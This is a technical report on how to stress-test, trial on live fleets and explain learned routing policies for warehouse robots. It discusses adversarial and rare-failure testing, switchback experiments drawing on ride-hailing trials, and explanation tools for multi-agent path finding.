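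This is because removing Z from between any two stops A and B leaves a round trip through the old stops, which cannot be shorter than the old best route. Any route with Z between A and B is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus detour(A, B), and the smallest possible detour is the one between P and Q.

For example, suppose a van visits the corners of a square with sides of 4 km, so its best route is 16 km long. A new customer lives half a kilometer outside the middle of the bottom side. Visiting the customer between the two bottom corners adds 0.12 km, and visiting at any other point in the route adds more. The new best route is therefore 16.12 km long, and the tester can compare the network's answer with it.

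Geisler and colleagues use gradients to search for the worst position for each new stop. They calculate how the network's error would change if the stop moved slightly, move the stop in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. If a stop breaks the detour condition, they move it back or leave it out.

They applied this attack to ConvTSP, a 2019 network that proposes routes. Adding five stops to 20-stop problems made its routes more than 2% longer than the best ones. This loss is modest, but a simple conventional rule's routes average 2.3% longer than the best on ordinary problems. A network that only judged whether a route of a given length existed did much worse, and the attack fooled it in most cases where such a route existed.

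The effect was even larger for NeuroSAT, another 2019 network, which judges whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Its accuracy fell from 89% on ordinary problems to 50% under attack. Random changes lowered it only to 86%, so testing with them would have missed most of the weakness. These figures come from early networks, and current ones may perform differently.

Training on the difficult problems helps only partly. It raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack from 50% to 54%, and Zhou and colleagues found that it can make a routing network worse on ordinary problems. They attribute this trade-off mainly to networks that are too small, and Geisler and colleagues had already argued that a large enough network need not face it. Zhou and colleagues instead train several copies of the network together, generating difficult problems by attacking whichever copy currently performs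 best. A separate network decides which copies learn from which problems. They report better results on both ordinary and difficult problems, but the fleet's computer would have to run every copy.

Warehouse fleets rarely allow a sound perturbation in the strict sense, because nobody knows the best possible throughput for a crowded floor. But some changes, such as renumbering the agents, should leave the result nearly the same. This is worth testing because a learned policy may use each agent's number as an input, as RAILGUN does. In Choe's tests, RAILGUN completed 0.52 tasks per step with eight agents but at most 0.01 with 10,000. Rescaling the agent numbers and distances to their range in training raised the 10,000-agent result to between 1.2 and 5.6, which is still poor.

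### Looking for rare failures

Testers can recognize gridlock without knowing the best solution. They can define it as, for example, 100 steps in which no robot reaches a goal, then search for conditions that cause it. Gradient-based methods are difficult to use on RL-RH-PP because a conventional search program turns the network's output into the robots' moves. Other methods only need to run the simulator and observe the outcome.

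One of these is adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software. The tester lists the random events that the simulator can produce, such as a stalled robot or a late task, and gives each a probability. A search program then chooses the events instead of leaving them to chance. Among all the runs that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

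Σ log p(xₜ),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the events at step t. The result is the most likely way for the fleet to fail, or at least the most likely that the search could find.

If each robot has a 1% chance of stalling in any cycle, and the fleet jams only when three particular robots stall at once, a jam happens in one cycle in a million. Random testing would need, on average, about 6,250 runs of 160 cycles to produce one jam. A search program can try combinations of stalls directly, starting with robots near a narrow aisle.

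Finding a jam does not show how often it would occur, because the program made the rare events happen. Importance sampling can correct for this. The tester raises the stall probability of those three robots from 1% to 20%, so that the jam occurs about once in 125 cycles, and counts each jam as (0.01/0.20)³, or 0.000125, of a jam. The estimated rate is 0.008 × 0.000125, which is again one in a million, but the tester needs far fewer cycles to get it. The estimate covers only this kind of jam, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

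Testers can search for difficult floor plans in the same way. Choe chose training maps similarly, sampling pieces of real street maps and favoring those with large open areas joined by narrow passages. In a working warehouse the shelves stay put, but a broken robot or a dropped box can block part of the floor. On a floor of 1,000 cells, a tester could try blocking each cell in turn. With 120 robots, RL-RH-PP needs about two and a half minutes of computing per run, so 1,000 runs would take almost two days on one computer. Testing all 499,500 pairs of blocked cells would take more than two years, so the tester would need a search program to pick the most promising pairs.

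The published results for RL-RH-PP and Choe's policy come from randomly generated tasks on maps chosen in advance, so they show little about how easy it would be to find a jam by deliberately searching for one.

### What the simulators leave out

Both simulators use the idealized moves of standard MAPF, in which turns take no time and there are no delays. In Varambally and colleagues' tests, throughput was about 23% higher when the planner used measured times than when it ignored turns. That gain is several times RL-RH-PP's 4% to 6% lead over the best competing methods, so the ranking of the methods could change on real robots.

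Delays are just as important. If each of 120 robots had a 1% chance of falling a step behind at every step, at least one would fall behind in 99.8% of five-step cycles. Nearly every cycle would then start from positions that differed from the previous plan, which never happened in the tests of RL-RH-PP. An action dependency graph would prevent collisions, but the waiting would still reduce throughput.

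Demand is also simpler in simulation. Zheng and colleagues pick each robot's next goal at random from the permitted locations, whereas real customers may all order the same product on the same day. Replaying a site's own order history would be a better test. Before trying a planner on a live fleet, engineers can also test it in a more detailed simulator, as Hönig and colleagues did with Amazon's.

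### How many clean runs are enough?

Zheng and colleagues describe deadlocks as uncommon but do not give a count. Even if none of the 16 runs for a given setting ended in gridlock, a fleet that locks up in one run out of six could have produced that result. The formula that Tayal and colleagues use for sampled runs would establish with 95% confidence only that the gridlock rate is below 17%.

To show with the same confidence that fewer than one shift in 1,000 ends in gridlock, testers need 2,995 independent shifts without gridlock. If one gridlock occurs, they need about 4,700 shifts in total. This standard is still not demanding, since a site with three shifts a day could meet it and have about one gridlock a year.

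The runs must also be as long as a shift. Varambally and colleagues measured an average of 1.25 seconds to drive one cell. If each step takes that long, 800 steps last about 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift has about 23,000 steps. RL-RH-PP with 120 robots would need about 74 minutes to compute its plans for one shift, so simulating 2,995 shifts would take one computer about five months, or 100 computers about a day and a half. This test is feasible, but much larger than the ones researchers usually publish.

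It is tempting to count replanning cycles instead of runs. Sixteen runs contain 2,560 cycles, which would seem to show a gridlock rate below 0.12% per cycle. But each cycle starts where the last one ended, so a floor that is clear now will probably be clear five steps later, and a jammed floor will probably still be jammed. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of cycles, m is the number in each run and r is the average correlation between cycles of the same run. With r = 0.1, the 2,560 cycles are worth about 150 independent ones. If each run is either clear or jammed throughout, r is 1 and they are worth only 16.

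Choe's longer tests show that short runs can mislead. On the Paris map, 10,000 agents completed an average of 33.8 goals per step over 2,500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the average fell to 23.4, which implies only about 20 goals per step after the first 2,500 steps. Congestion had built up in one part of the map, possibly because traffic could leave that part only the way it had entered. At 1.25 seconds per step, even these longer runs would last only about three and a half hours.

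The result also applies only to the network the engineers tested. Choe trained the same design three times with different random seeds. With 20,000 agents and the most computing time, the three networks completed 54.9, 40.0 and 67.5 goals per step. Choe also changed the training procedure so that the network learned more slowly toward the end, and gave agents with canceled moves a second choice. With both changes, all three new networks kept up their throughput on the Paris map. Retraining can therefore remove a failure, but it could also introduce one.

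A company that retrains its policy every month would need about 36,000 clean shifts a year to keep making the one-in-1,000 claim. It could replay the same 2,995 shifts for each new network, which is a good way to check that old failures have not returned. But if engineers adjust the network until it passes those shifts, a clean result is only weak evidence of how it will perform on others, so the final test needs shifts that nobody has used before.

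## What can a trial on a live fleet show?

A live trial includes the late robots and uneven demand that simulators leave out. But it is slower, riskier and harder to interpret than a simulation, because a routing policy changes traffic for every vehicle on the floor, including those it does not control.

### Leaving the old policy in control

The safest test is shadow running, in which the new policy receives the same live data as the current one and computes routes that the robots do not follow. Engineers can learn whether the software runs fast enough for the real fleet, whether it crashes on inputs that the simulator never produced, and how often the collision shield would have changed the policy's first moves.

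Shadow running cannot show the traffic that the new policy's own routes would create. Suppose traffic in an aisle flows freely with up to ten robots, and the new policy sends six robots there in every cycle because the aisle is empty. On a live floor, 30 robots could be heading for it after five cycles. In shadow mode, the robots follow the old policy's routes, so the aisle is still empty at the start of each cycle and the new policy's choice looks sensible every time.

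Recorded traffic is enough to test forecasts like those in *DEEPFLEET*, because it includes what the robots did next. It cannot show what would have happened if the robots had taken different routes.

Off-policy evaluation tries to get more out of such logs. It requires an old policy that chose partly at random, with known probabilities. Engineers give more weight to recorded sequences in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. For a sequence of H decisions, the weight is

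weight = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. The average of weight times outcome is then an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would perform, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

Long sequences are a problem because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy picks the left or right aisle with equal probability, and the new one picks left 80% of the time. Each left turn multiplies a sequence's weight by 1.6, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.4. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per decision. Dividing the number of sequences by the average squared weight gives a rough measure of how much information they hold. By this measure, 10,000 sequences of 10 decisions are as informative as about 460 sequences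 collected under the new policy, and 10,000 sequences of 20 decisions are as informative as only 21. RL-RH-PP ranks up to 120 robots in each of the 160 cycles of a simulated run.

Many conventional planners never choose at random. If the old planner never sends robots down a certain aisle, the logs contain no evidence of what would happen if it did. Evaluating only short sequences lowers the variance but leaves out congestion that builds up later.

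### Why splitting the fleet misleads

An ordinary randomized trial would assign half the robots to each policy and compare the results. This assumes that a robot's result does not depend on which policy the other robots follow. On a shared floor it does, a problem statisticians call interference.

Two hypothetical policies show how misleading the comparison can be. When the whole fleet uses the old policy, a trip takes 90 seconds. The "detour" policy sends its robots around a central crossing for part of the trip, which adds 10 seconds to each of their trips but shortens a queue that delays everyone. If p is the share of the fleet under the new policy, a trip takes 70 + 30(1 − p) seconds for its robots and 60 + 30(1 − p) for the rest. The "right-of-way" policy lets its robots go ahead of the others, who lose as much time in total as its robots save. A trip takes 90 − 20(1 − p) seconds for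 its robots and 90 + 20p for the rest.

| Invented policy | New-policy robots, split fleet | Old-policy robots, split fleet | Apparent effect | Whole fleet under new policy | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 85 s | 75 s | 10 s slower | 70 s | 20 s faster |
| Right-of-way | 80 s | 100 s | 20 s faster | 90 s | None |

An operator relying on the split trial would reject the useful policy and approve the useless one. Adding robots to the trial would not fix this, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

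Ride-hailing has the same problem. According to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), Lyft did not split its users to test a learned matching system, because the system was meant to spread drivers better across a city, which would also have helped the users in the comparison group.

A company could compare whole warehouses instead, since they do not share aisles. But warehouses differ in layout, fleet size and demand. *Late Autumn* (2026), a study of planners adapted to a single site, points out that each warehouse runs largely the same processes every day. Comparing a warehouse with itself at different times is therefore attractive.

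### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment runs the whole fleet under one policy at a time, and a random schedule determines which policy runs when. The main statistical treatment is *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020), which divides the trial into T periods and records an outcome Yₜ, such as throughput, for each.

One policy's effects can last into the next policy's periods. A jam may take an hour to clear, for example. If this carry-over effect lasts at most m periods, period t gives a clean result only when the same policy ran from period t − m through t. The estimated effect is

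τ̂ = (1 / (T − m)) Σₜ Yₜ (Nₜ / P(Nₜ = 1) − Oₜ / P(Oₜ = 1)),

where the sum runs from m + 1 to T. Nₜ is 1 if the new policy ran throughout those m + 1 periods and 0 otherwise, and Oₜ is the same for the old policy. Dividing by the probabilities makes up for the periods that do not count, so the estimate is correct on average over all possible schedules.

For example, take four periods with m = 1 and the schedule new, new, old, old. Period 2 counts toward the new policy and period 4 toward the old. Period 3 is dropped because it comes right after a switch. If a separate coin toss set the policy in each period, the pairs "new, new" and "old, old" each had a probability of 1/4, so each result gets a weight of 4. If one toss set the first two periods and another the last two, each pair had a probability of 1/2, and the weight is only 2. With a toss in every period, the weight doubles for each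 extra period of carry-over, much as the weights grow in off-policy evaluation.

Bojinov and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is smallest when the coin is fair and the tosses are m periods apart, with the first and last blocks twice as long. No weight then exceeds 4. If carry-over lasts two hours, the operator tosses the coin about every two hours. In a simulation with 120 periods and m = 2, tossing every period raised the worst-case variance by 26%, and tossing every three periods raised it by 4%.

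Even the best schedule can leave a large error. When the outcome was 10 in every period under both policies, the typical error was 5.2, because a schedule with more clean periods for one policy makes that policy look better. Engineers can remove much of this error by forecasting each period's throughput before the trial and analyzing only the deviations from those forecasts. If every result stays within 5% of its forecast, the typical error is at most 2.6% of throughput by the same worst-case formula.

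To test whether a result could be due to chance, engineers keep the recorded outcomes fixed, draw thousands of other schedules using the same coin-toss method, and recompute the estimate for each. If few of these estimates are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A placebo trial can check the whole procedure. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) includes one in a simulation of 300 ride-hailing cars, in which both "policies" charge the same price, so a sound test should rarely find a difference.

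### How long each period should be

Underestimating how long carry-over lasts is worse than overestimating it. In another of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was 3 and carry-over lasted two periods. Assuming three periods still gave the right answer on average, with about 50% more variance, but assuming one period gave an average estimate of 2.

*Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) shows that an estimate with such an error can still be very precise. In its simulated queue, the true effect of a policy was 0.561. Switching every 10 time units gave an estimate of 0.262, every 50 gave 0.440, and every 100 gave 0.499. The standard deviation was never above 0.007, even though the shortest periods gave an estimate less than half the true effect.

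Operators can check their assumption about how long carry-over lasts by running two trials, one designed for a short carry-over and the other for a longer carry-over. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption of a short carry-over was probably wrong.

Fixed-length periods can also line up with shift changes or truck arrivals, so *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the time between switches random. A company with many sites can give each its own schedule, which *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) works out in detail. But large sites can dominate the result. According to *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), uneven sizes multiply the variance from disruptions to a whole site or period by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. If nine sites have 100 robots each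 and a tenth has 1,000, this factor is about 3, so the ten sites average out local disruptions about as well as three equal ones would.

### What ride-hailing companies found

Lyft ran its switchback for a month in 2021, in all its regions. For each pair of neighboring periods, the company randomly chose one policy for the first and used the other for the second. A week later it reversed the order, so each policy ran at the same hours of the week. It discarded data from just before and after each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the learned system took over, so Lyft had to use periods longer than four hours. Periods that long were unusual for the company and made the trial slower.

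Azagirre and colleagues report that the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

DiDi tested its system for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours with a rule that minimized pickup distance. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports the change in drivers' total income:

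| City | Live trial | Simulation | Ride requests in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.98% | +4.28% | 4.5 million |
| II | +1.26% | +1.36% | 6.1 million |
| IV | +0.28% | not reported | 1.0 million |
| V | −0.74% | not reported | 0.5 million |
| VI | +0.15% | not reported | 0.2 million |

The weighted average gain is 1.34%, again without confidence intervals. The millions of requests make the result look more certain than it is, because all requests in the same three-hour period share the same weather and traffic, and two weeks contain only 112 such periods per city. A day contains exactly eight periods, so strict alternation would give each policy the same hours every day unless the company reversed the order.

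The live gain in City I was less than half the simulated gain. This may be partly because DiDi tested a limited version of the software. Also, one component from the simulation could not run at full scale because the live system had no simple way to supply the performance data it needed.

Neither system used a neural network to estimate the value of having a driver in a given place. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning too opaque for such a critical real-time system. Uber does use one. Its *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports a 0.52% increase in driver earnings and a 2.2% reduction in rider cancellations in a series of global switchbacks. The company doesn't give the length of the trials or the uncertainty of these estimates.

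Effects this small require a great deal of data. Suppose two neighboring periods typically differ by 10% through chance alone. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about

(2.8 × 10% / effect)²

pairs of periods. A 0.52% effect takes about 2,900 pairs. With four-hour periods, that is more than two and a half years at one site, or about ten days in 100 cities. A 5% effect takes 32 pairs, or 11 days at one site.

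### Trials on a warehouse floor

A single warehouse with reasonably steady throughput could therefore test for a gain as large as the 4% to 6% that RL-RH-PP achieved over its best rivals in simulation. But there appears to be no published live trial of a learned warehouse routing policy. Amazon gave a 10% figure for DeepFleet without describing a trial design.

Jams would make such a trial harder to analyze than one in ride-hailing. If the new policy causes a jam just before a switch, the jam carries over and counts against the old policy. Discarding the data around each switch prevents this error, but it can also remove the evidence of the jam. Engineers should therefore record every jam separately, along with the policy that was running when it began.

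Frequent switching can also prevent a slow failure from developing. In Choe's Paris simulation, throughput looked good for the first 2,500 steps, or 52 minutes at 1.25 seconds per step. A trial that switched policies every hour might therefore have cleared the congestion before anyone noticed it.

### Expanding in stages

Companies usually limit the damage from a bad policy by giving it control gradually, with alarms and a way back to the old one. DiDi went from simulation to the five-city trial and then to a full launch in one city. Uber followed its switchbacks with deployment in more than 400 cities. A warehouse operator could use stages like these:

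| Stage | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, slow computation, invalid routes | Congestion from the policy's own routes |
| A few robots or one zone | Faulty handovers, robots that get stuck | Congestion when the policy controls the whole floor |
| Switchback on a whole floor | Changes in throughput, jams that form within one period | Slow build-up, rare failures, trouble on other layouts |
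| Full launch at one site | Build-up over days, effects of seasonal demand | Trouble at other sites, very rare failures |
| Launch at many sites | Failures tied to a particular layout | Failures too rare to appear yet |

A good result at one stage may not carry over to the next. Robots under the invented right-of-way policy take 72 seconds per trip when they make up a tenth of the fleet, 80 seconds when they make up half and 90 seconds when they make up all of it. The early gain came entirely from delaying the robots still under the old policy.

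A full launch also removes the comparison group. After the launch in late December 2021, DiDi compared the city with 36 others that still used the old method, weighted to match the city's earlier trend. The estimated improvement was 5.35% in an undisclosed mix of measures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* suggests that this was higher than the switchback estimate because switchbacks underestimate long-term effects, but that seasonal changes may also have contributed. An operator can keep a more direct comparison by returning to the old policy for a few randomly chosen periods each month, as long as each period lasts much longer than the carry-over.

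## Can a change of route be explained to an operator?

When a robot stops two cells short of its goal, turns around and drives away, an operator may want to know whether it is about to hit something, why it did not carry on, or what the software has learned that makes it send robots backward. These questions need different explanations. A program can show that a plan is free of collisions without giving any reason for the plan. To show why the planner chose this route over another, a program has to compute the other route, but it does not have to look inside the network. Only explaining what the network has learned requires research on the network itself, and the evidence for such explanations is the weakest.

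In an invented example, five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, form an aisle one robot wide. A side bay opens off cell 2, and shelves fill the rest of the floor. Robot R is in cell 3 and must reach cell 5, while robot Q is in cell 5 and must reach cell 1. RL-RH-PP's network ranks Q above R, so Q drives straight through and R has to get out of the way.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
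| R's cell | 3 | 2 | bay | bay | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Q's cell | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R arrives at step 7, although its goal was only two steps away.

### Checking a plan by eye

If the operator's screen shows whole routes as lines, the routes of R and Q overlap in cells 2 to 5, and the operator cannot tell whether the robots are there at the same time. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use a method called segmentation to remove the overlap. A program cuts the plan into time segments and draws a separate picture of each. If Cᵢ is the set of cells that robot i occupies during a segment, then for any two robots i and j,

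Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅.

No cell appears on two robots' paths in the same picture, even at different steps, so the lines never cross. People notice crossing lines quickly.

Cutting a finished plan is easy. The program extends the current segment one step at a time until a robot enters a cell that another robot has used in that segment, then starts a new one. This always gives the fewest possible pictures for that plan. R and Q need three:

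| Picture | Steps | R's cells | Q's cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | bay | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

Every plan for these two robots needs at least three pictures, because R passes through cell 2 on its way into the bay, Q then uses the cell, and R needs it again on the way back. A plan can easily need more. If R waits one step in cell 3 before backing up, it still arrives at step 7, but the program has to draw four pictures.

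The number of pictures grows quickly on a busy floor. With 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid, plans from ordinary Conflict-Based Search (CBS) needed about 24. Kottinger and colleagues therefore changed the planner to look for plans that need fewer pictures. Their version of CBS treats a cell that forces a new segment as a conflict to plan around, even when no robots would collide there.

This makes the planning problem much harder. For a fixed number of robots, ordinary path finding takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the map, but finding a plan that fits into a given number of pictures is NP-complete even for two robots. When the most practical variant plans a path for one robot, it treats every cell that another robot uses during a segment as blocked for the whole segment. If a robot drives through three cells at steps 3, 4 and 5, all three stay blocked from step 3 to step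 5. The new path then never adds a picture, but the planner can miss valid plans.

With this shortcut, the 30-robot plans needed about 6 pictures instead of 24, and computing time was similar to that of ordinary CBS, but the robots' paths became longer. In a smaller example, four robots crossing an intersection needed two pictures if they took the shortest routes and one if they took detours. A warehouse with a collision shield would probably not accept detours on every trip so that a person can check the plan. The method makes more sense where a supervisor must approve a plan before anything moves, as in airport traffic or hazardous materials storage.

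Under the formal definition, the pictures also leave out the move from the last step of one segment to the first step of the next. Two robots that swapped cells during that move would collide, but no lines would cross in either picture. The planner rules out such swaps separately, but an operator who wants an independent check would have to compare the end of each picture with the start of the next. Kottinger and colleagues measured computing time, path length and the number of pictures, but did not test how reliably people spot errors in them.

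The operator also wants to know why R has to back away. Even a perfect set of pictures does not explain this, because it shows only that R will not hit anything.

### Asking why the robot did not go the other way

People who ask for a reason usually have an alternative in mind. The operator expected R to drive on to cell 5, so a useful answer compares the plan with that alternative. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation and the alternative the foil.

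For RL-RH-PP, an engineer can get part of the answer by giving the planner the order that the operator expected. With R ranked above Q, R drives straight to cell 5 and Q has no way out. With its penalty of 100 for a robot without a free path, RL-RH-PP's cost formula gives the expected order a cost of

(2 + 4 + 100) / 2 = 53,

and the chosen order costs (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5. "R backs away because Q could not leave the aisle otherwise" is therefore a correct account of the choice between these two orders. The check takes well under a second, but it does not explain why the network proposed the order, or whether a better one exists that the network did not propose.

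Bogatarkan and Erdem (2020), in *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization*, handle a wider range of questions with answer-set programming. In this approach, an engineer writes down the rules that a valid plan must obey, and a general-purpose solver looks for a plan that satisfies them all. The rules cover collisions, battery levels, slow zones and the places a robot must visit. An operator can ask 14 types of question: four about waiting, four about charging, five about routes, and one about why no plan exists. For a question about an existing plan, the program works as follows:

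1. It adds a rule that forbids the behavior the operator asked about.
2. If the solver still finds a plan, the program reports that the behavior was unnecessary and shows the alternative.
3. If the solver finds none, the program turns the relevant rules into penalties and looks for the plan that breaks as few of them as possible.
4. It reports the broken rules as the reason for the behavior.

An operator might ask why R enters the bay. If the bay is forbidden, no valid plan remains, and the least bad plan sends R straight ahead into Q in cell 4 at step 1. The program would report that R has to use the bay to avoid colliding with Q.

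If the operator instead asks why R waits in the bay, the program would report that R does not have to wait there, because it can wait one step in cell 3 and still arrive at step 7. This is true and could help an engineer find wasteful plans, but it does not explain why R waited. The planner may simply have picked one of two equally fast paths.

Bogatarkan and Erdem give an example that shows why an operator may need to ask more than once. Two robots are heading for the same cell, and one of them waits. When the engineer asks why, the program forbids that robot to wait and finds an equally good plan in which the other robot waits. The engineer then asks about the other robot. The program now forbids both robots to wait and finds that they would collide. The engineer has learned that one robot must wait and that it does not matter which.

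Answers of this kind depend only on the rules and the map, so they would be the same whether a neural network, a search program or a person had made the plan. That makes them reliable, but they describe what was possible, which is not always why the system acted as it did.

Operators may also question which robot does which job. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that lets the operator propose a different assignment, computes the resulting schedule and routes, and compares them with the original plan. If the alternative is impossible, the program gives the cause. Otherwise, it uses a template to describe the differences that exceed 10%.

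In one rescue scenario, giving a job to a dump truck instead of an ambulance lengthened the mission from about 46 to 63 minutes. The explanation listed the dump truck's speed as 4 meters per second and the ambulance's as 40. The planner's choice was sensible given those speeds, but the ambulance's correct speed was 8, so an attentive operator could see that someone had entered the wrong number.

Schneider and colleagues place their work in a 2022 taxonomy by Brandao and colleagues, which draws on a user study to classify the questions and explanations that people prefer in multi-agent path finding. In that taxonomy, CE-MRS answers questions about the plan, and its explanations use measures of the problem, such as time. An operator who asks why the network ranked Q above R is asking about the policy, and comparing travel times answers that question only indirectly.

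### What the network seems to have learned

Zheng and colleagues looked for patterns in RL-RH-PP's priority orders during one simulated run with 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map. They paused the run at replanning cycles 0, 30 and 100. Each time, they drew 100 orders from the network and colored every robot on the map by its average rank. They made the same heat maps for random orders.

If priority orders are drawn at random, each robot's average position is likely to be near the middle. Over 100 draws, that average falls between about 45 and 56 in 95% of cases, so a robot that averaged 20 would stand out. The network's heat maps had such contrasts at cycles 30 and 100, where robots in congested areas had higher priority than the rest.

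In a further test, Zheng and colleagues used random orders until cycle 30, when congestion was building up, and then switched to the network. The number of tasks completed per cycle began to rise at about cycle 45, and by cycle 100 the floor was much less congested than with random orders throughout. They compared each robot's direction at cycle 45 with the direction of its shortest path. Some robots at the edge of the jam were moving away from their goals, as R does in the invented case. This opened a narrow aisle for the robots stuck behind them.

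Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to recognize bottlenecks and clear them. Their results support some parts of this conclusion better than others. The switch at cycle 30 is an experiment, because the fleet was in the same state and only the source of the orders changed. It is good evidence that the learned orders relieved this jam, though luck may have contributed, since this was a single run.

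An engineer can also easily test whether a robot backed away because of its low rank, by moving it to the top of the order, leaving the others as they were and running the planner again. If the robot now drives forward, its low rank caused it to back away.

The heat maps are weaker evidence about why the network ranks robots as it does. They show that crowding and high priority occur together, but robots in a jam have other things in common. They tend to be in certain parts of the map, and the network stores learned numbers for every drivable cell, so it might favor robots in a particular aisle whether or not the aisle is crowded. It might also respond to the length of the robots' remaining paths.

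Researchers would have to change the network's input to separate these explanations. They could keep one robot's path unchanged, remove the other robots from the aisle, and see whether that robot's priority falls. They could also create the same jam in an aisle that is usually empty. If the robots there received high priority too, crowding would be a more convincing explanation than location.

Averages can also mislead an operator who cares about one robot. A robot that ranks first in half of the draws and last in the other half has the same average rank as one that is always in the middle. The fleet follows only one order in each cycle, so R's rank in that order is more useful than its color on a heat map.

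Other methods examine the numbers inside a network. In probing, a researcher trains a simple model to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a robot will soon be stuck. If the predictions are accurate, the network contains that information but may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns that nobody has named in advance. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, applied one to a network that plans the shortest round trip through 100 stops. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, and its routes were about 99% optimal. For each stop, the network computes a list of numbers x. The autoencoder, which is a second network, approximates this list as a sum of learned patterns called features:

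x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is a feature, zⱼ is how strongly it is active for this stop, and b is a constant. Narad and colleagues allowed four times as many features as there are numbers in x, but only a tenth of them could be active for any one stop. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognizable thing instead of a mixture.

They trained the autoencoder on data from 100,000 problems. For each feature, they overlaid ten problems on one chart, colored the stops by how active the feature was, and looked for patterns. Some features were active for stops on the outer boundary, others for stops in dense clusters, and others along a line that divided the stops into groups. A human planner might use similar ideas.

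Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational. They placed the stops at random in a square, so the outermost stops were usually near its sides, and a "boundary" feature could therefore just reflect a stop's position. They have proposed, but not yet run, tests of whether a feature predicts the network's next choice after controlling for the stops' coordinates, and whether switching the feature off changes that choice and the length of the route.

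Their network also solves an easier problem than a warehouse policy does, since it routes one vehicle through fixed stops with no traffic. But the same approach could work on RL-RH-PP. Researchers could look for a feature that is active for robots in blocked aisles, switch it off and see whether those robots lose their priority. A result like that would explain R's detour better than a heat map does. A decision-tree copy of the policy would be easier to read than a feature or a heat map, but its explanations apply to the original network only where the two produce the same output.

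### When the explanation outlives the plan

RL-RH-PP replans every five steps, or about every six seconds if a step takes 1.25 seconds. In the invented case, R has left the bay by then and is back in cell 3. The next plan might send it into the bay again to let a third robot out. An operator who had just read that R was making way for Q would see R back away again, and the explanation on the screen would be wrong.

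Explanation methods that solve the planning problem again can be far too slow for a continuously replanned fleet. Bogatarkan and Erdem measured the average time to answer each type of question in small simulated warehouses. The table gives the fastest and slowest types.

| Test | Fastest type of question | Slowest type of question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 30 cells | 0.24 s | 0.48 s |
| 4 robots, 30 cells | 3.4 s | 100 s |
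| 2 robots, 60 cells | 57 s | 110 min |
| 2 robots, 60 cells, each search limited to 100 s | 47 s | 181 s |

Doubling the size of the floor made the answers at least a hundred times slower. On the larger floor, a question about waiting took about 57 seconds to answer, or nine of RL-RH-PP's replanning cycles. If a robot's route had a 10% chance of changing in each cycle, it would stay the same through ten cycles only 35% of the time, so the program might give a correct answer about a plan that has already been replaced.

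One remedy is to attach conditions to the explanation. "R is making way for Q" is true as long as Q ranks above R and needs a cell that R would otherwise block. A program could check both conditions in every cycle, which takes very little computing, and remove the message when either fails. The message could also leave out details that change often. For example, it could say "R will continue when Q has left the aisle" instead of "R will continue at step 4", which becomes false if Q is late.

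Another remedy is to change the plan less. *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (Bogatarkan, 2021) describes a planner for fleets that new robots join while others are driving. It first tries to keep the existing robots' paths and change only the timing of their waits. In one example on a nine-cell grid, a fourth robot joined three others. No four-step plan could fit it in, so the planner allowed five. The three existing robots each waited one step and then followed their old routes. An explanation of where they were going would still have been correct, although their arrival times had changed. Reusing paths was also much faster than replanning everything, but keeping old routes can reduce throughput.

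Engineers who investigate a jam afterward can wait several minutes for a program to answer each question from the recorded floor state. The slow methods are therefore better suited to reviewing a shift than to helping an operator during one.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

An explanation can make an operator trust a route without helping the operator judge it better. A program that always produces a plausible reason for backing away might persuade people to accept a robot that backs away for no good reason. A useful study therefore has to include errors and count how many of them people find.

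Schneider and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with 22 participants, 11 in each group, though the paper's breakdown by gender adds up to 27. One group received sentences from CE-MRS, and the other received tables from an earlier method, CMAoE. Each participant reviewed six rescue missions with four vehicles and seven jobs. In four of the missions, the researchers had planted five errors in the data about the vehicles or jobs. Participants first judged whether the plan was correct. If they suspected an error, they could propose alternatives, read the explanations and edit the data.

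| Measure | CMAoE tables | CE-MRS |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 29.5% | 62.7% |
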